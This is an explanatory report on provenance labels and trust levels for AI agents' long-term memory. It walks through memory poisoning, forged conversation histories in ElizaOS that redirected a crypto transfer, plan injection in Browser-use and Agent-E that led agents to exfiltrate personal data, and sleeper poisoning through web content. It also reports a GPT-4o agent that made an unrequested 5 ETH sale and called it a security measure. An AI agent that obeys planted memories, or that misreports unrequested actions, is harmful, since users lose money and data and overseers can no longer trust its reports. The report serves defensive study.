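# Trust levels for an AI agent's retrieved memory: source labels, planning and retrieval quotas

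## How an agent's memory is written, retrieved and used in planning

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps and calls other software, known as tools, to search the web, read files or make payments. A language model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so developers give many agents a long-term memory, a store outside the model that keeps text from earlier sessions and supplies some of it to the model in later ones. Each stored item, called a memory entry, might be a user's preference, a line from a web page, a company rule or the agent's summary of last week's work.

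These entries have very different authors, and the agent plans from all of them. A trust level is a rank that a designer gives an entry based on its provenance, the record of who or what wrote it and through which channel it arrived. A high rank does not make an entry true. A memo from the finance department and a flyer left on a windscreen could each be right, but nobody should pay an invoice on the basis of the flyer. Labels on data are an old idea in computer security. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents record their evidence, counts a 1976 model of secure information flow among its foundations. Agents add a difficulty because a language model receives both its instructions and its information as text.

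### One booking, step by step

This example uses an agent that books travel for a company's staff. Its users and memory entries are invented, but it has the same abilities as a real test agent. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, built a simple travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents to demonstrate an attack on memory. The assistant could book, retrieve and cancel trips and read outside websites.

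In March an employee, Priya, mentions that she likes aisle seats. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper largely from Huawei Canada, distinguishes four channels for writing to an agent's memory. First, Priya may tell the agent to remember her preference, and the agent stores what she dictated. Second, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before every conversation) may ask the agent to save anything useful, which leaves the choice to the model. Third, in compaction, the model summarises the conversation and saves the summary, either when the session ends or when the conversation approaches the limit of the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Fourth, some agents turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. In every channel except the direct command, the model's judgement determines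 what is stored, and the text it judges includes any web page the agent has just opened.

The system then saves the text, usually with an embedding, which is a long list of numbers that a separate model computes from the text. Passages with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Systems differ a good deal in whether they also save the author. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares its own design with other memory systems and reports that Mem0 loses provenance when it updates an entry and Memobase deletes sources, while Supermemory keeps the source passage and ByteRover keeps a record for each entry. The individual verdicts need some caution because they are a maker's account of its competitors.

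In June Priya asks for a flight to Lisbon. The system computes an embedding *q* for her request and compares it with the embedding *e* of each entry, commonly by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *e*) = (*q* · *e*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*e*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results, and the denominator is the product of their lengths as vectors. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of positions, but this example uses two. If *q* = (3, 4), an entry from a travel blog at (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96 and the company's travel policy at (5, 0) scores 15/25 = 0.60, so the blog ranks above the policy.

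The formula does not take into account who wrote an entry. If the finance department and an anonymous website supply the same sentence, the two entries have the same embedding and the same score. *FluctlightDB* (2026), a description of a memory database by its makers, argues that a close match can still be the wrong answer because it is an unverified rumour. A designer who wants the source to affect the ranking has to add a separate term for it. FluctlightDB's search adds a bonus for verified sources so that they outrank chat.

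Top-k retrieval passes the *k* highest-scoring entries to the model. With *k* = 5, five near-copies of one blog post could fill every place. A retrieval quota is meant to prevent this by limiting how much of the retrieved text one source may supply. Some agents load memory without searching it. Dash and colleagues studied Hermes, an agent from Nous Research that loads its saved memory into the system prompt when a session starts, so a bad entry is present in every later session, whether or not it is relevant. They also studied OpenClaw, which retrieves memory only when it calls a search tool.

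Software then joins the system prompt, the retrieved entries, Priya's request and any tool results into one prompt. The model processes this prompt as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Dash and colleagues point out that the sequence has no structural boundary between instructions and data. A developer can attach a source label that stays with the blog entry, but if the label is only more text in the prompt, its effect depends on how the model responds to it.

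From this prompt the model generates a plan to search for flights, pick an aisle seat and charge the company card. It then outputs a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. A bad memory entry affects only text until the software runs the call and charges the card. The tool's reply goes back into the context, the agent may save part of it to memory, and the cycle begins again.

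Dash and colleagues represent the memory system as *M* = (*S*, *W*, *R*). *S* is the store, the function *W* takes the current context and produces an update to the store, and the function *R* takes a query and returns a set of entries. As defined, neither function takes an entry's author as an input.

### Who writes the entries

The travel agent's store might contain the following.

| Source | Example entry | Channel |
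|---|---|---|
| Operator | "Fares above €800 need a manager's approval." | Policy file that the company loads |
| Current user | "I prefer an aisle seat." | Priya's chat in March |
| Another user | "We always stay at the hotel by the station." | A colleague's chat, in a shared store |
| Tools and outsiders | "This airline charges €60 for a cabin bag." | Web page that a tool fetched |
| The agent itself | "Booked Lisbon via Madrid because the direct flight was full." | Summary at the end of a session |

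The row for tools covers a wide range of sources. A booking tool returns the airline's own record of a reservation, whereas a web-reading tool returns whatever a stranger chose to publish. A label that gives only "tool" as the source hides that difference. Entries from other users raise a separate problem, because a colleague's honest preference is wrong for Priya. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with synthetic users in which a pooled store returned one person's entries to another. Partitioning the store, filtering entries by owner or checking ownership after retrieval could each block the leak.

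"System-written" can mean two things when it describes an entry. Strictly, it means written by the operator, like the approval rule, which the company wrote and answers for. People also use it for text written by the agent, such as the summary in the last row, because "the system" produced it. The summary needs different treatment from the rule because it may contain Priya's words, a tool's result, a blogger's claim and the model's own guess, all stated as fact in one sentence. A designer who gives it the operator's trust level allows laundering, in which a rewrite makes untrusted content appear to come from a trusted source.

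Such a summary can mislead even without an attacker. In a test described by Lin and colleagues, a user made a claim in one session, and agents sometimes stored it in more confident terms than the user had used. Wang and colleagues therefore want a memory to keep raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and later revisions separate. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) builds this into the storage format by requiring each model-generated claim to link to the source passage that supports it. Some of what the agent's side produces does deserve trust. A receipt that the booking software wrote when it issued the ticket is good evidence that a booking exists, while a model's statement that it exists is weaker evidence, even if both are in the same log.

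### Truth, provenance and authority

When someone asks whether an agent should "trust" a memory entry, they may be asking whether it is true, who wrote it, or what it may cause. In this report, "authority" means what an entry is allowed to cause, from informing an answer to triggering a payment.

Priya is the best source on which seat she prefers, so knowing that she wrote the entry is strong evidence that it is true, and choosing an aisle seat because of it does no harm. But if she had written that her trips need no approval, the company's approval rule would still apply, even though the entry was hers.

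The €60 bag fee, by contrast, may be accurate, out of date or invented, and a flag marking it as web text does not show which. The agent could check the fee against the airline's booking system. Until then, it can reasonably use the figure to compare fares, as long as it tells Priya where the number came from. If the agent discarded the entry because an outsider wrote it, it would lose the kind of information it reads web pages to find.

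Suppose the memory store contains an order to pay €400 to a transfer company for airport pickups. Fact-checking is of little use here because an order is neither true nor false. It matters who gave the order, whether that person could commit the money, and whether the order covers this trip. Even an authentic order may have lapsed. Lin and colleagues note that a former policy can be relevant to a historical audit but ineligible as guidance for today's task.

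A single trust score is simpler to build, and it works for the seat preference because reliable authors tend to write true things and hold the relevant permissions. It fails when a source's reliability doesn't match the truth of what it wrote or its permissions. For example, a true fee from an unknown page scores low although it is useful, and an honest mistake in the operator's policy scores high. Lin and colleagues, several of whom also develop a memory system called MemOS, treat admission to memory as one check and ask for two more before an action relies on the stored value, one on its factual basis and one on the permission to act. Separate checks are needed because, as Wang and colleagues observe, a false memory can cause an action "while supporting nothing".

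### Memory poisoning and prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. In the indirect form, which Unit 42 describes, the text is in outside content such as an email, a web page or a document. If the travel agent opens a hostile page in June, the injected text can distort the June booking. If the agent has no long-term memory, the text stops affecting it when that session ends.

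Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content stored so that it influences later sessions, and one successful write is enough. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, also includes short-term memory in the definition it uses in its threat list for agents. If Priya returns in September with a different request, long after the page has gone, the model receives the entry as part of the agent's existing knowledge. An injected instruction can cause the write, but so can a false statement that looks like the useful information the agent has been told to save.

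Prompt injection filters often miss poisoning attempts written as plain statements. Dash and colleagues tested four filters against memory poisoning. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model as a guard. It caught 84.44% of attempts with explicit markers, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.50% of attempts without them. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning did not help.

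On a benchmark of 3,240 cases, Dash and colleagues put hostile text into outside content, checked whether the agent stored it, and then opened a new session with a related question to see whether the entry changed the agent's behaviour. The average write rate was 66.67% on Hermes and 34.25% on OpenClaw. Of the stored entries, 64.70% affected the later session on Hermes and 17.40% on OpenClaw. Dash and colleagues call the write rate the attack success rate, although it includes entries that never affected a later session. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging across classes gives a combined rate, for entries that were both stored and affected the later session, of about 43% on Hermes and 5% on OpenClaw.

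The paper attributes the gap to Hermes writing to memory readily and loading it automatically. That is plausible, but the agents also differ in other ways, and the experiment did not vary these features one at a time. Both agents ran on only one model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark supplied the hostile text in a labelled block rather than through a live tool call, so the percentages are poor estimates of what would happen in deployment.

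The effect of an attack also depends on the type of memory the attacker gets stored. A false fact about a bag fee is one of several things the model considers, whereas a stored plan or procedure supplies the steps the agent follows. A step added to a procedure therefore runs whenever the agent uses it, even on trips unrelated to the session that created it. On Hermes, the only one of the two agents that writes procedures from experience, hostile procedures entered memory a little less often than false facts (58.33% against 64.50%) but affected later behaviour more often (61.67% against 42.12%). These rates do not measure how much harm each caused.

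Harmful procedures can also spread as agents revise and build on them. Hermes revises its procedures after use, and Dash and colleagues warn that a run without errors counts as confirming every step, even a hostile one. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which agents learned new skills from old ones over several rounds. Deleting the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also deleting every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

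### Four places to intervene

A defence can intervene when the agent writes a memory entry, when the system retrieves entries, when the model reads them, or just before the agent acts.

When an agent writes to memory, software can refuse the entry, hold it for review or record its provenance. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches an entry that carries a digital signature, a source label and a chain of links back to the user's request and the tool call behind it. The signature would reveal later tampering, but not whether the original text was false. Dash and colleagues favour checking entries at this stage. They argue that a plausible falsehood looks legitimate as input and becomes suspect only when compared with a statement of what the agent may store. However, a check at this stage has to be made before anyone knows what the entry will influence, perhaps months later.

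At retrieval, the system knows the user and the request, so it can also exclude other people's entries, rank entries by source or apply a quota. When the model reads the retrieved entries, flags and training can encourage it to treat a web page as information rather than a command, but this protection depends on the model's behaviour. Ordinary software outside the model can check actions before the agent takes them. Such a check can block the €400 transfer however persuasive the stored order was, but it will not correct a false bag fee in a written answer, because giving the answer involves no restricted action.

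Lin and colleagues divide the life of a memory more finely, into six phases, including separate phases for storage, sharing between agents, and forgetting and rollback. OWASP likewise recommends snapshots, so that an operator can investigate a poisoned store and restore an earlier state. Such repairs, like any rule that depends on source, need a record of where each entry came from. If the system discards an entry's author, neither a ranking formula nor a payment check can reliably recover that information later.

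## Altered histories and altered plans in ElizaOS, Browser-use and Agent-E

ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building agents that post on social media, trade cryptocurrency and send payments. One agent can serve many people on several platforms, including Discord and X, and it stores the whole history of these conversations in an external database. The plug-ins that make posts and transfers regularly receive parts of that history, whichever person or platform it came from. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) showed that one person could use this shared memory to redirect another person's payment.

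### From a message on Discord to a payment on X

The researchers, from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation, carried out the attack themselves in March 2025. Using the attacker's account on Discord, they sent the agent one long message, most of which imitated ElizaOS's conversation log. The forged log showed an administrator ordering the agent to send every transfer to a particular address, the agent agreeing, and the agent later applying the order to someone else's request. The message ended with a question about flowers. The agent answered only that question, but ElizaOS saved the whole message.

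An account on X then asked the agent to send 0.001 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) to an address given in the request. ElizaOS loaded the shared history, including the forged lines. The model wrote a transfer call with the attacker's address in place of the requested one, and the plug-in carried it out. The agent's public reply named the wrong address, but the transfer was confirmed about half a minute later. The transfer took place on Sepolia, a test network for Ethereum software, so nobody lost money.

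ElizaOS keeps a wallet's private keys away from the model, and the researchers found that this protection worked. The attacker didn't need the keys, though, because the model chose the recipient and the plug-in that held the keys relied on that choice.

Patlan and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler attack, a reply on X that asked the agent for a transfer. The agent complied and sent real money on the main Ethereum network. The researchers then put outside text between tags and instructed the model to treat tagged text as data. This defense stopped the simple request but did not stop the attack that used a forged history.

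The tags also failed when nothing had been forged. When the agent's owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel, none of the prompt-based defences on X blocked a malicious transfer request. The researchers attribute this to the model seeing a similar action in its history and taking the new request to be consistent with it. The stored record was true, but it should not have counted in favour of a stranger's request.

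### Why "user" is too coarse a label

If ElizaOS had attached a "user-written" flag to each entry, the attacker's planted message from Discord and the genuine request on X would have carried the same label and trust level, because both came from users. A rule that ranks users above web pages, or operators above users, could not have distinguished them.

The names in ElizaOS's log made matters worse because they were ordinary text that anyone could type. One message from one account could therefore look to the model like several messages from an administrator, the agent and another customer. In their revision of *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* for the 2026 Financial Cryptography conference, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues point out that neither ElizaOS nor the model verifies where a memory came from.

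A useful label must record which user wrote the entry. The software should take that identity from the logged-in Discord or X account and store it in a field that the message's author cannot edit. The label also needs a scope that specifies which people and purposes the entry may be used for. On ElizaOS, a member's message could reasonably inform a summary of the group's views on a proposal, but it should not determine where another user's payment goes.

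Scope matters because shared memory is useful. Many ElizaOS agents serve decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups that vote and hold funds through blockchain software. Their members want an agent that remembers last month's debate, including what other people said. An agent that kept a completely separate memory for each member could not do this.

Some memory systems already record part of the information such a label needs. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to one account. Mem0 attaches user, agent, session and application identifiers to its entries. It stores everyone's entries in the same physical database and filters them at retrieval. The filter depends on the application supplying the right identifier, so a developer who gave every visitor to a Discord bot the same identifier would recreate ElizaOS's problem.

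*NeuSymMS* (2026) describes a memory system that also distinguishes whom a fact is about. The system scopes facts to a user, an agent or a workflow, and puts only user-scoped facts into prompts. This is meant to keep details such as those in a stranger's CV out of the profile of the person who asked the agent to read it.

Even without an attacker, agents can use the wrong person's entry when they also have the right one. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes agents that share experience and preferences across users. One design retrieved ten preferences and reserved seven of those places for the current user's own. When the researchers removed the reservation and ranked everything by similarity, fewer than two of the ten belonged to the current user on average, and performance fell. But an audit of failed outputs found agents applying other users' values even with the reservation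 in place. The study therefore favours retrieving preferences only from the current user's own store. Leaving out an entry that should never apply to the current user is safer than relying on the model to ignore it.

### CrAIBench

The ElizaOS attack is a demonstration on one agent. To measure how often models follow planted memories, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark of 166 blockchain tasks and 685 attack cases. The tasks fall into three groups: trading, DAO votes and digital collectibles, and basic operations such as transfers. The main results come from testing GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the 135 multi-step tasks, which have 564 attack cases. Software compared the simulated accounts before and after each run to check whether the attack had succeeded.

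The researchers delivered the same core text in two ways. For prompt injection, they placed it in the data returned by the agent's tools, inside an urgent message that addressed the model by name. For memory injection, they placed it under a neutral line introducing a summary of past plans and actions. In both cases, the prompt included a notice that the text was data, not instructions. This notice is in effect a flag, but a weak one, because it is only more text in the prompt.

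On Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models, memory injection succeeded in 55.1% of cases and prompt injection in about 1%. On GPT-4o mini, the rates were about 82% and 45%. These figures pool the three task groups and three system prompts. The Default prompt had no security advice beyond the notice about data. The Secure prompt warned specifically about risky content in memory, and the Confirmation prompt told the agent to get the user's explicit approval before any transaction. The published results for all four models, pooled by system prompt, are as follows.

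| System prompt | Prompt injection succeeded | Memory injection succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Secure | 25% | 71% | 87% |
| Confirmation | 9% | 49% | 35% |

The Secure prompt halved the success rate of prompt injection with almost no downside, but it reduced the success rate of memory injection by only about a sixth. In one published run with this prompt, GPT-4o read a planted summary that presented an extra sale of 5 ETH as the user's security policy. It made the sale, completed the purchase the user had asked for, and reported both, describing the sale as a security measure.

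The Confirmation prompt had the lowest attack rates, but it also stopped most of the ordinary work. The agent probably paused to ask for approval that the benchmark had no user to give, so some of the fall in successful attacks came from the agent doing less of everything. The prompt also didn't help GPT-4o mini on the DAO and collectibles tasks, where memory injection succeeded in 89% of cases with the Confirmation prompt and 85% with the Default one. D'Oleire Uquillas, in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, an account of the research for Princeton's AI Lab, adds that an agent could ask for permission and still offer the attacker's address as the default.

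Part of the gap between the two kinds of attack may come from the role assigned to the malicious text and have little to do with memory. In the run that Patlan and colleagues print in full, the planted memory reaches the model as a second user message, whereas a prompt injection arrives in a tool's output. Developers often train models to give more weight to user messages than to tool output. An operator who loads memory this way gives every stored entry, whoever wrote it, the same standing as a message from the current user.

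Memory injection also did not always outperform prompt injection. On basic blockchain operations with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the Default prompt, prompt injection scored 90% and memory injection scored 78%.

The benchmark puts the planted text straight into the retrieved block, so the 55.1% assumes that the attacker has already got the entry stored and retrieved. It does not measure the chance that an attack on a real agent would succeed from start to finish. It is closest to the second of the two rates Dash and colleagues measured, the share of stored entries that affect a later session. The newest of the four models dates from February 2025, and current models may resist better.

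#### Detectors and fine-tuning

The researchers next put three prompt-injection detectors in front of GPT-4o, with the Secure prompt still in place. They set two of them, Meta's PromptGuard 2 and ProtectAI 2, to flag fewer than 10% of harmless inputs. PromptGuard 2 missed about half of the planted memories, and ProtectAI 2 missed more. The third, DataSentinel, was barely better than no detector and raised false alarms on 40% of harmless tasks. Patlan and colleagues suspect that the detectors look for commands, whereas a planted memory reads like a record of something the agent has already accepted. That fits the earlier finding that PromptArmor caught far fewer poisoning attempts when they contained no explicit markers.

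Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on chosen examples, did much better. The team trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model, on 2,199 blockchain requests with planted memories and 3,000 ordinary requests. Each example included brief reasoning that led to the correct tool call. They then tested the model on 31 single-step tasks with 121 attack cases.

Training cut attack success from 85.1% to 1.7% (from 103 cases to 2) and raised the share of cases in which the model did the user's task correctly under attack from 44.6% to 85.1%. Giving the untrained model a defensive prompt instead left attack success at 55.4% and reduced correct task completion under attack to 19.0%. The reasoning in the training examples mattered, since attack success was about 8.3% when the model was trained without it.

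These results cover only single-step tasks, and the team reports no test against an attacker who knew about the training and adapted to it. CrAIBench covers ordinary operation, corrupted memory and corrupted tool output, but it has no scenario in which a stored memory helps with the task. A model that had learned to ignore its memory altogether could score just as well, so the 1.7% doesn't measure utility retained, the share of the memory's normal usefulness that survives the defence.

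### Plan injection in Browser-use and Agent-E

An agent's plan is also stored text, and someone may be able to edit it. Browser-use and Agent-E are open-source agents that operate a web browser for a user, for example to find a recipe or compare products. The workshop paper *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) shares most of its authors with the ElizaOS work. It tests what happens when an attacker changes the text that such an agent keeps about its task.

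Even within a single task, the software must resend the model the state of its work at every step. In Browser-use, a controller model picks the next step based on the user's goal and a stored record of the steps so far. In Agent-E, a planner model writes a list of subtasks and a second model carries them out in the browser. After each subtask, the planner compares progress with the stored plan, revises the plan if necessary and hands over the next subtask.

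The paper writes what Agent-E's planner receives in session *i* at step *t* as

*c* = (*p*, *d*, *k*, *h*, *P*)

where *p* is the user's instruction, *d* is outside data such as web pages, *k* is fixed knowledge including the system prompt, *h* is the history of the session and *P* is the plan. Plan injection replaces *P* with *P* ⊕ *δ*, the same plan with the attacker's steps added. The other four parts stay as they were, so a filter that inspects web pages for hostile text has nothing to find. Agent-E discards its plan when the session ends, which means that the altered plan affects later steps and not later sessions.

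#### Who can change the plan

Services such as ChatGPT and Claude keep conversation history on the provider's servers, where outsiders have few ways to edit it. Agents built on open frameworks may keep their history and plans on the user's device or with another company's cloud service. Patlan and colleagues list unprotected local files, cloud storage and compromised browser extensions as ways an attacker could reach this data. They also cite a DeepSeek database containing chat histories and access tokens that the security firm Wiz found open to the public in January 2025. That case shows that companies do leave stored context exposed, but not that anyone had altered a plan.

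The researchers inserted the text themselves. They call this the weakest form of the attack because the attacker cannot change the user's instruction, the web pages, the system prompt or the code. But the success rates apply only to an attacker with write access to a stored plan, which is much more access than someone who publishes a web page normally has.

#### Why the altered plan looks like the agent's own

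The planner model has no memory of writing the plan it receives, so the text in the prompt is its only evidence of what it planned earlier. A step added by an attacker appears in the same place and format as the steps the model generated, and the model continues from it. The defences in the experiment were instructions to distrust content retrieved from the web, so they did not cover the plan.

The model can still detect that a step is unrelated to the user's request, and Agent-E's planner often did. The researchers therefore varied how well the added steps fitted the task. Some were unrelated to it ("non-contextual") and others concerned the same subject ("task-aligned"). For the theft of personal data, they also tried "context-chained" steps, where an intermediate step gives the agent an apparent reason to look up the data. For example, a recipe search might lead to nearby restaurants,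 then to the user's address, and then to a site the attacker controls.

The first benchmark tested Agent-E, with GPT-4o as its planner, on four kinds of attack, with 15 examples of each and five runs per example. Task-aligned steps made the agent state a chosen opinion in 94.7% of runs and promote a product in 78.7%, but give a false fact in only 18.7%. Non-contextual steps produced the chosen opinion in 70.7% of runs and never produced the false fact. The agent can check a fact on the web, but not an opinion such as which gadget is the most influential. Some of the successful opinion attacks were absurd, so their high success rate indicates weak checking more than serious harm.

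The most important attack is the theft of personal data. In this benchmark, non-contextual steps never achieved it, while task-aligned steps succeeded in 35.6% of runs and context-chained steps in 53.3%.

#### The 17.7% and the "3x"

The paper's abstract describes this last difference as "a 17.7% increase" in attack success, but the figure is in percentage points (53.3 − 35.6 = 17.7). The relative increase is about 50% (53.3 / 35.6 ≈ 1.5).

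The 35.6% rate is also inconsistent with 75 runs (fifteen examples with five runs each), because no whole number of successes out of 75 gives that percentage. Both rates fit 45 runs, where 16 successes give 35.6% and 24 give 53.3%. If the privacy test had only 45 runs, the difference is eight successes, and chance could account for a good part of that.

A second benchmark supports the same conclusion, however. In each of its 45 realistic web tasks, the attacker tried to make the agent send the user's name, date of birth and address to an outside site. Another language model wrote the added steps to suit what the agent was doing. With no defences, both prompt injection and plan injection succeeded in more than 80% of attempts. Security guidelines in the system prompt and tags around web content sharply reduced the success of prompt injection. With those defences in place, the success of plan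 injection depended on how well the added steps fitted the agent's task.

| Added steps | Browser-use | Agent-E |
|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | 31% | 20.6% |
| Context-chained | 63% | 46% |

The "up to 3x" figure has two different meanings. In the full paper's abstract, it means that plan injection is up to three times as successful as comparable attacks through the prompt. In the same paper's list of contributions and the workshop abstract for *Context manipulation attacks*, it compares context-chained steps, which fit the context, with steps that ignore it.

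The second meaning of "3x", which compares context-chained steps with non-contextual ones, matches the printed numbers. On Browser-use, context-chained steps succeeded in 63% of attempts and non-contextual steps in 19%, a ratio of about 3.3. The first meaning depends on the defended prompt-injection rates, which the paper shows only as bars in a chart. It is therefore safest to read "3x" as how much a good pretext helps an attacker who can already edit the agent's stored context.

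Patlan and colleagues attribute Agent-E's lower rates to its separate planner, which can compare each step with the user's request. That is plausible, but the two agents differ in other ways, and the team's earlier ElizaOS paper described Browser-use as having a planner too. The comparison also works only against steps that look out of place. The researchers measured embedding similarity for a sample of the attacks and found context-chained steps close to both the user's task and the attacker's goal, so a filter that rejected irrelevant steps would tend to let them through.

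### Which remedies would have stopped which attack

Both papers recommend memory with strict isolation and integrity guarantees, but neither implements or tests it. Still, how each attack worked shows where three common remedies would have helped. The second row refers to another test on ElizaOS, in which Patlan and colleagues wrote an entry directly into an agent's database and redirected a transfer on a different test network.

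| Attack | Storage on a protected server | Integrity check | Separation by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged history sent through Discord | No | No | Yes |
| Entry written directly into ElizaOS's database | Yes, if the attacker cannot reach the server | Yes, if the attacker lacks the key | No |
| Steps added to a stored plan | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Hostile web page that leads the agent to change its own plan | No | No | No |

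**Storage on a protected server** keeps the plan away from browser extensions and other software on the user's device. It does not stop the Discord attack, because that attacker never touched the database. ElizaOS received the message through its normal channel and stored it as designed. The protection also depends on the server's access rules. Many ElizaOS agents already use online storage, which the researchers regard as a possible way in for attackers.

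**An integrity check** detects changes made after the software saved the text. Trusted software holds a secret key *K*. When it saves a plan *P*, it also computes a short code

*t* = MAC(*K*, session ‖ step ‖ *P*)

where MAC stands for message authentication code and ‖ joins the parts into one string. Before the agent uses the plan again, the software recomputes the code from the text it has just read and compares the result with *t*. If someone has added a step, the two codes differ and the software rejects the plan. The session and step numbers prevent an attacker from putting back an older plan that was once genuine. A digital signature, such as the one that *Clawed and Dangerous* proposes for memory entries, does the same job with a pair of keys. Either way the secret key has to be out of reach. If a hostile extension can read it from the user's device, the extension can produce a valid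 code for its own plan.

The forged Discord history would have passed this check because nobody altered the message after it arrived. Signing could still have helped a little if ElizaOS had signed each message together with its sender's account and rebuilt the log from the signed fields. The forged lines would then have appeared inside a single message from one Discord account, though the model might still have followed them.

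**Separation by user** addresses the Discord attack. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes SEAGENT, a system that keeps a separate context, memory and record of tool use for each user, so that one person's data cannot affect another person's session. This would have kept the message from Discord away from the request on X. The separation has to cover every place where agents leave text for later. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which some agents that researchers had given harmful goals passed them on through shared files when the memory interface was switched off. Separation does not help when the attacker can write to the victim's own store, or when the hostile text arrives in the victim's own session.

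ElizaOS's creator, Shaw Walters, and the attack's lead author, Atharv Singh Patlan, disagree about a related remedy, access control. According to HEAL Security's *New attack can steal cryptocurrency by planting false memories in AI chatbots*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, Walters holds that proper access control can mitigate the risk, while Patlan maintains that the attack gets around role-based defences. They may have different controls in mind. A rule about who may order a transfer would have stopped the stranger who asked for money on X, but not the redirected payment if the person on X was allowed to order transfers, because that person did order one and the attacker changed only its destination.

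Checking the content of the call would have caught that. The request on X contained the correct address, so ordinary software could have compared it with the address in the transfer call and blocked the transfer if they differed. This works less well when the user asks the agent to pay the same person as last time, since the address then has to come from memory. Patlan and colleagues discuss a fixed list of approved addresses and confirmation by email or phone. They say a fixed list is impractical for people who often pay new addresses, and they would keep manual confirmation as a last resort because it defeats the purpose of automation. Manual confirmation still seems worthwhile for large or irreversible payments.

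None of the three storage remedies deals with a plan that was bad when the agent wrote it. *Mind the Web* (2025) describes attacks on browser agents through comments, posts and advertisements on popular websites. The agent's model reads the hostile text, takes it for a legitimate command and updates the plan. If the software then signs that plan, the signature is valid and every later integrity check succeeds. The signature shows which software stored the plan and that nobody has changed it since. Someone deciding whether the plan should run would also need a record of the pages and messages the agent had read when it wrote each step.

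## Web content saved by an assistant as a fact about its user

Suppose Priya asks her travel assistant to summarise an article about Lisbon, and text in the article leads the assistant to save a note that she prefers a certain hotel chain, which she never said. Two months later she asks for a hotel, and the assistant finds the note and books one from that chain. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) calls this sleeper memory poisoning, because the false note does nothing until a later conversation makes it relevant.

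The attack needs much less access than editing a stored plan. The attacker controls one outside document that the user gives to the assistant, such as a web page, an email or a code repository. They cannot see or change the memory store, and they take no part in the later conversation.

### Written, retrieved and acted on

Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether an assistant would save false statements about its user to memory, using 700 pairs of an ordinary document and a false statement. In 500 pairs, the statement was about a preference, a belief or a personal detail, such as a favourite brand or a credit card debt. In the other 200, it was about how an agent should carry out tasks, such as where to send exported files. The researchers wrapped every statement in the same reusable text, which they had developed through an automated search on other models. Another language model judged whether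 the saved entry kept the attacker's meaning.

They tested the later stages separately to get enough cases even from models that seldom saved false entries. They put 400 of the false statements into a store alongside ordinary entries and opened new conversations without the original document. Half of the conversations were on a topic related to the false entry.

The table gives percentages for assistants that save memories with their own tool. The writing rates come from the 500 and 200 pairs. The other rates come from 100 related conversations per cell, in which a separate model chose the entries to retrieve. "Acted on" is the share of cases in which a retrieved entry changed the assistant's answer or action as the attacker intended.

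| Model | Preferences and beliefs: written | Retrieved | Acted on | Agent actions: written | Retrieved | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 94 | 42 | 97.0 | 98 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 92 | 54 | 91.5 | 96 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 91 | 69 | 6.5 | 94 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90 | 83 | 67.0 | 95 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 91 | 78 | 81.0 | 95 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 95 | 85 | 88.5 | 95 | 80 |

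The 99.8% for GPT-5.5 is only the rate at which it saved false statements (499 of 500). It acted on about half of those it later retrieved. Multiplying its three rates for preferences and beliefs (0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54) gives about 50% for the whole attack. The product is a rough guide because the stages used different samples. For agent actions it gives 69%, while the combined rates that Pulipaka and colleagues report across models for related conversations range from 3.0% to 66.0%. Their combined rates for preferences and beliefs in related conversations range from 41.0% to 73.9%.

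Another much-quoted range, 60–89%, comes from the last column of the table. According to the results in *Hidden in Memory*, it is the share of retrieved entries that the agent acted on, in related conversations only. The paper's introduction instead calls it a retrieval rate, and the conference listing describes it as a share of successful injections.

The attack mostly failed in unrelated conversations, where the separate model retrieved the false entry in 3–18% of cases and the combined rate never exceeded 5%. Some assistants skip this retrieval step. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as placing every saved memory in the context. The false entry would then always be present, and only the model's judgement would keep it out of an answer where it is irrelevant.

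How often an assistant saves the false statement also depends on the attacker's wording and the software around the model. When the researchers used an earlier technique, hiding the statement in a fake user review, GPT-5.5 saved 4.2% of the statements about preferences and beliefs. When a separate memory manager decided what to save, the tuned attack succeeded for 75.0% of such statements. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false entry in 24 of 25 attempts on their public websites. Those attempts repeated attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so they show that the attack transfers to real products but don't give a success rate for new attacks.

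### The subject of an entry and its author

In these cases, the assistant mislabels what it saves. An entry that begins "The user prefers" is about Priya and belongs to her account, but an outsider wrote it, so the subject and the author need separate fields.

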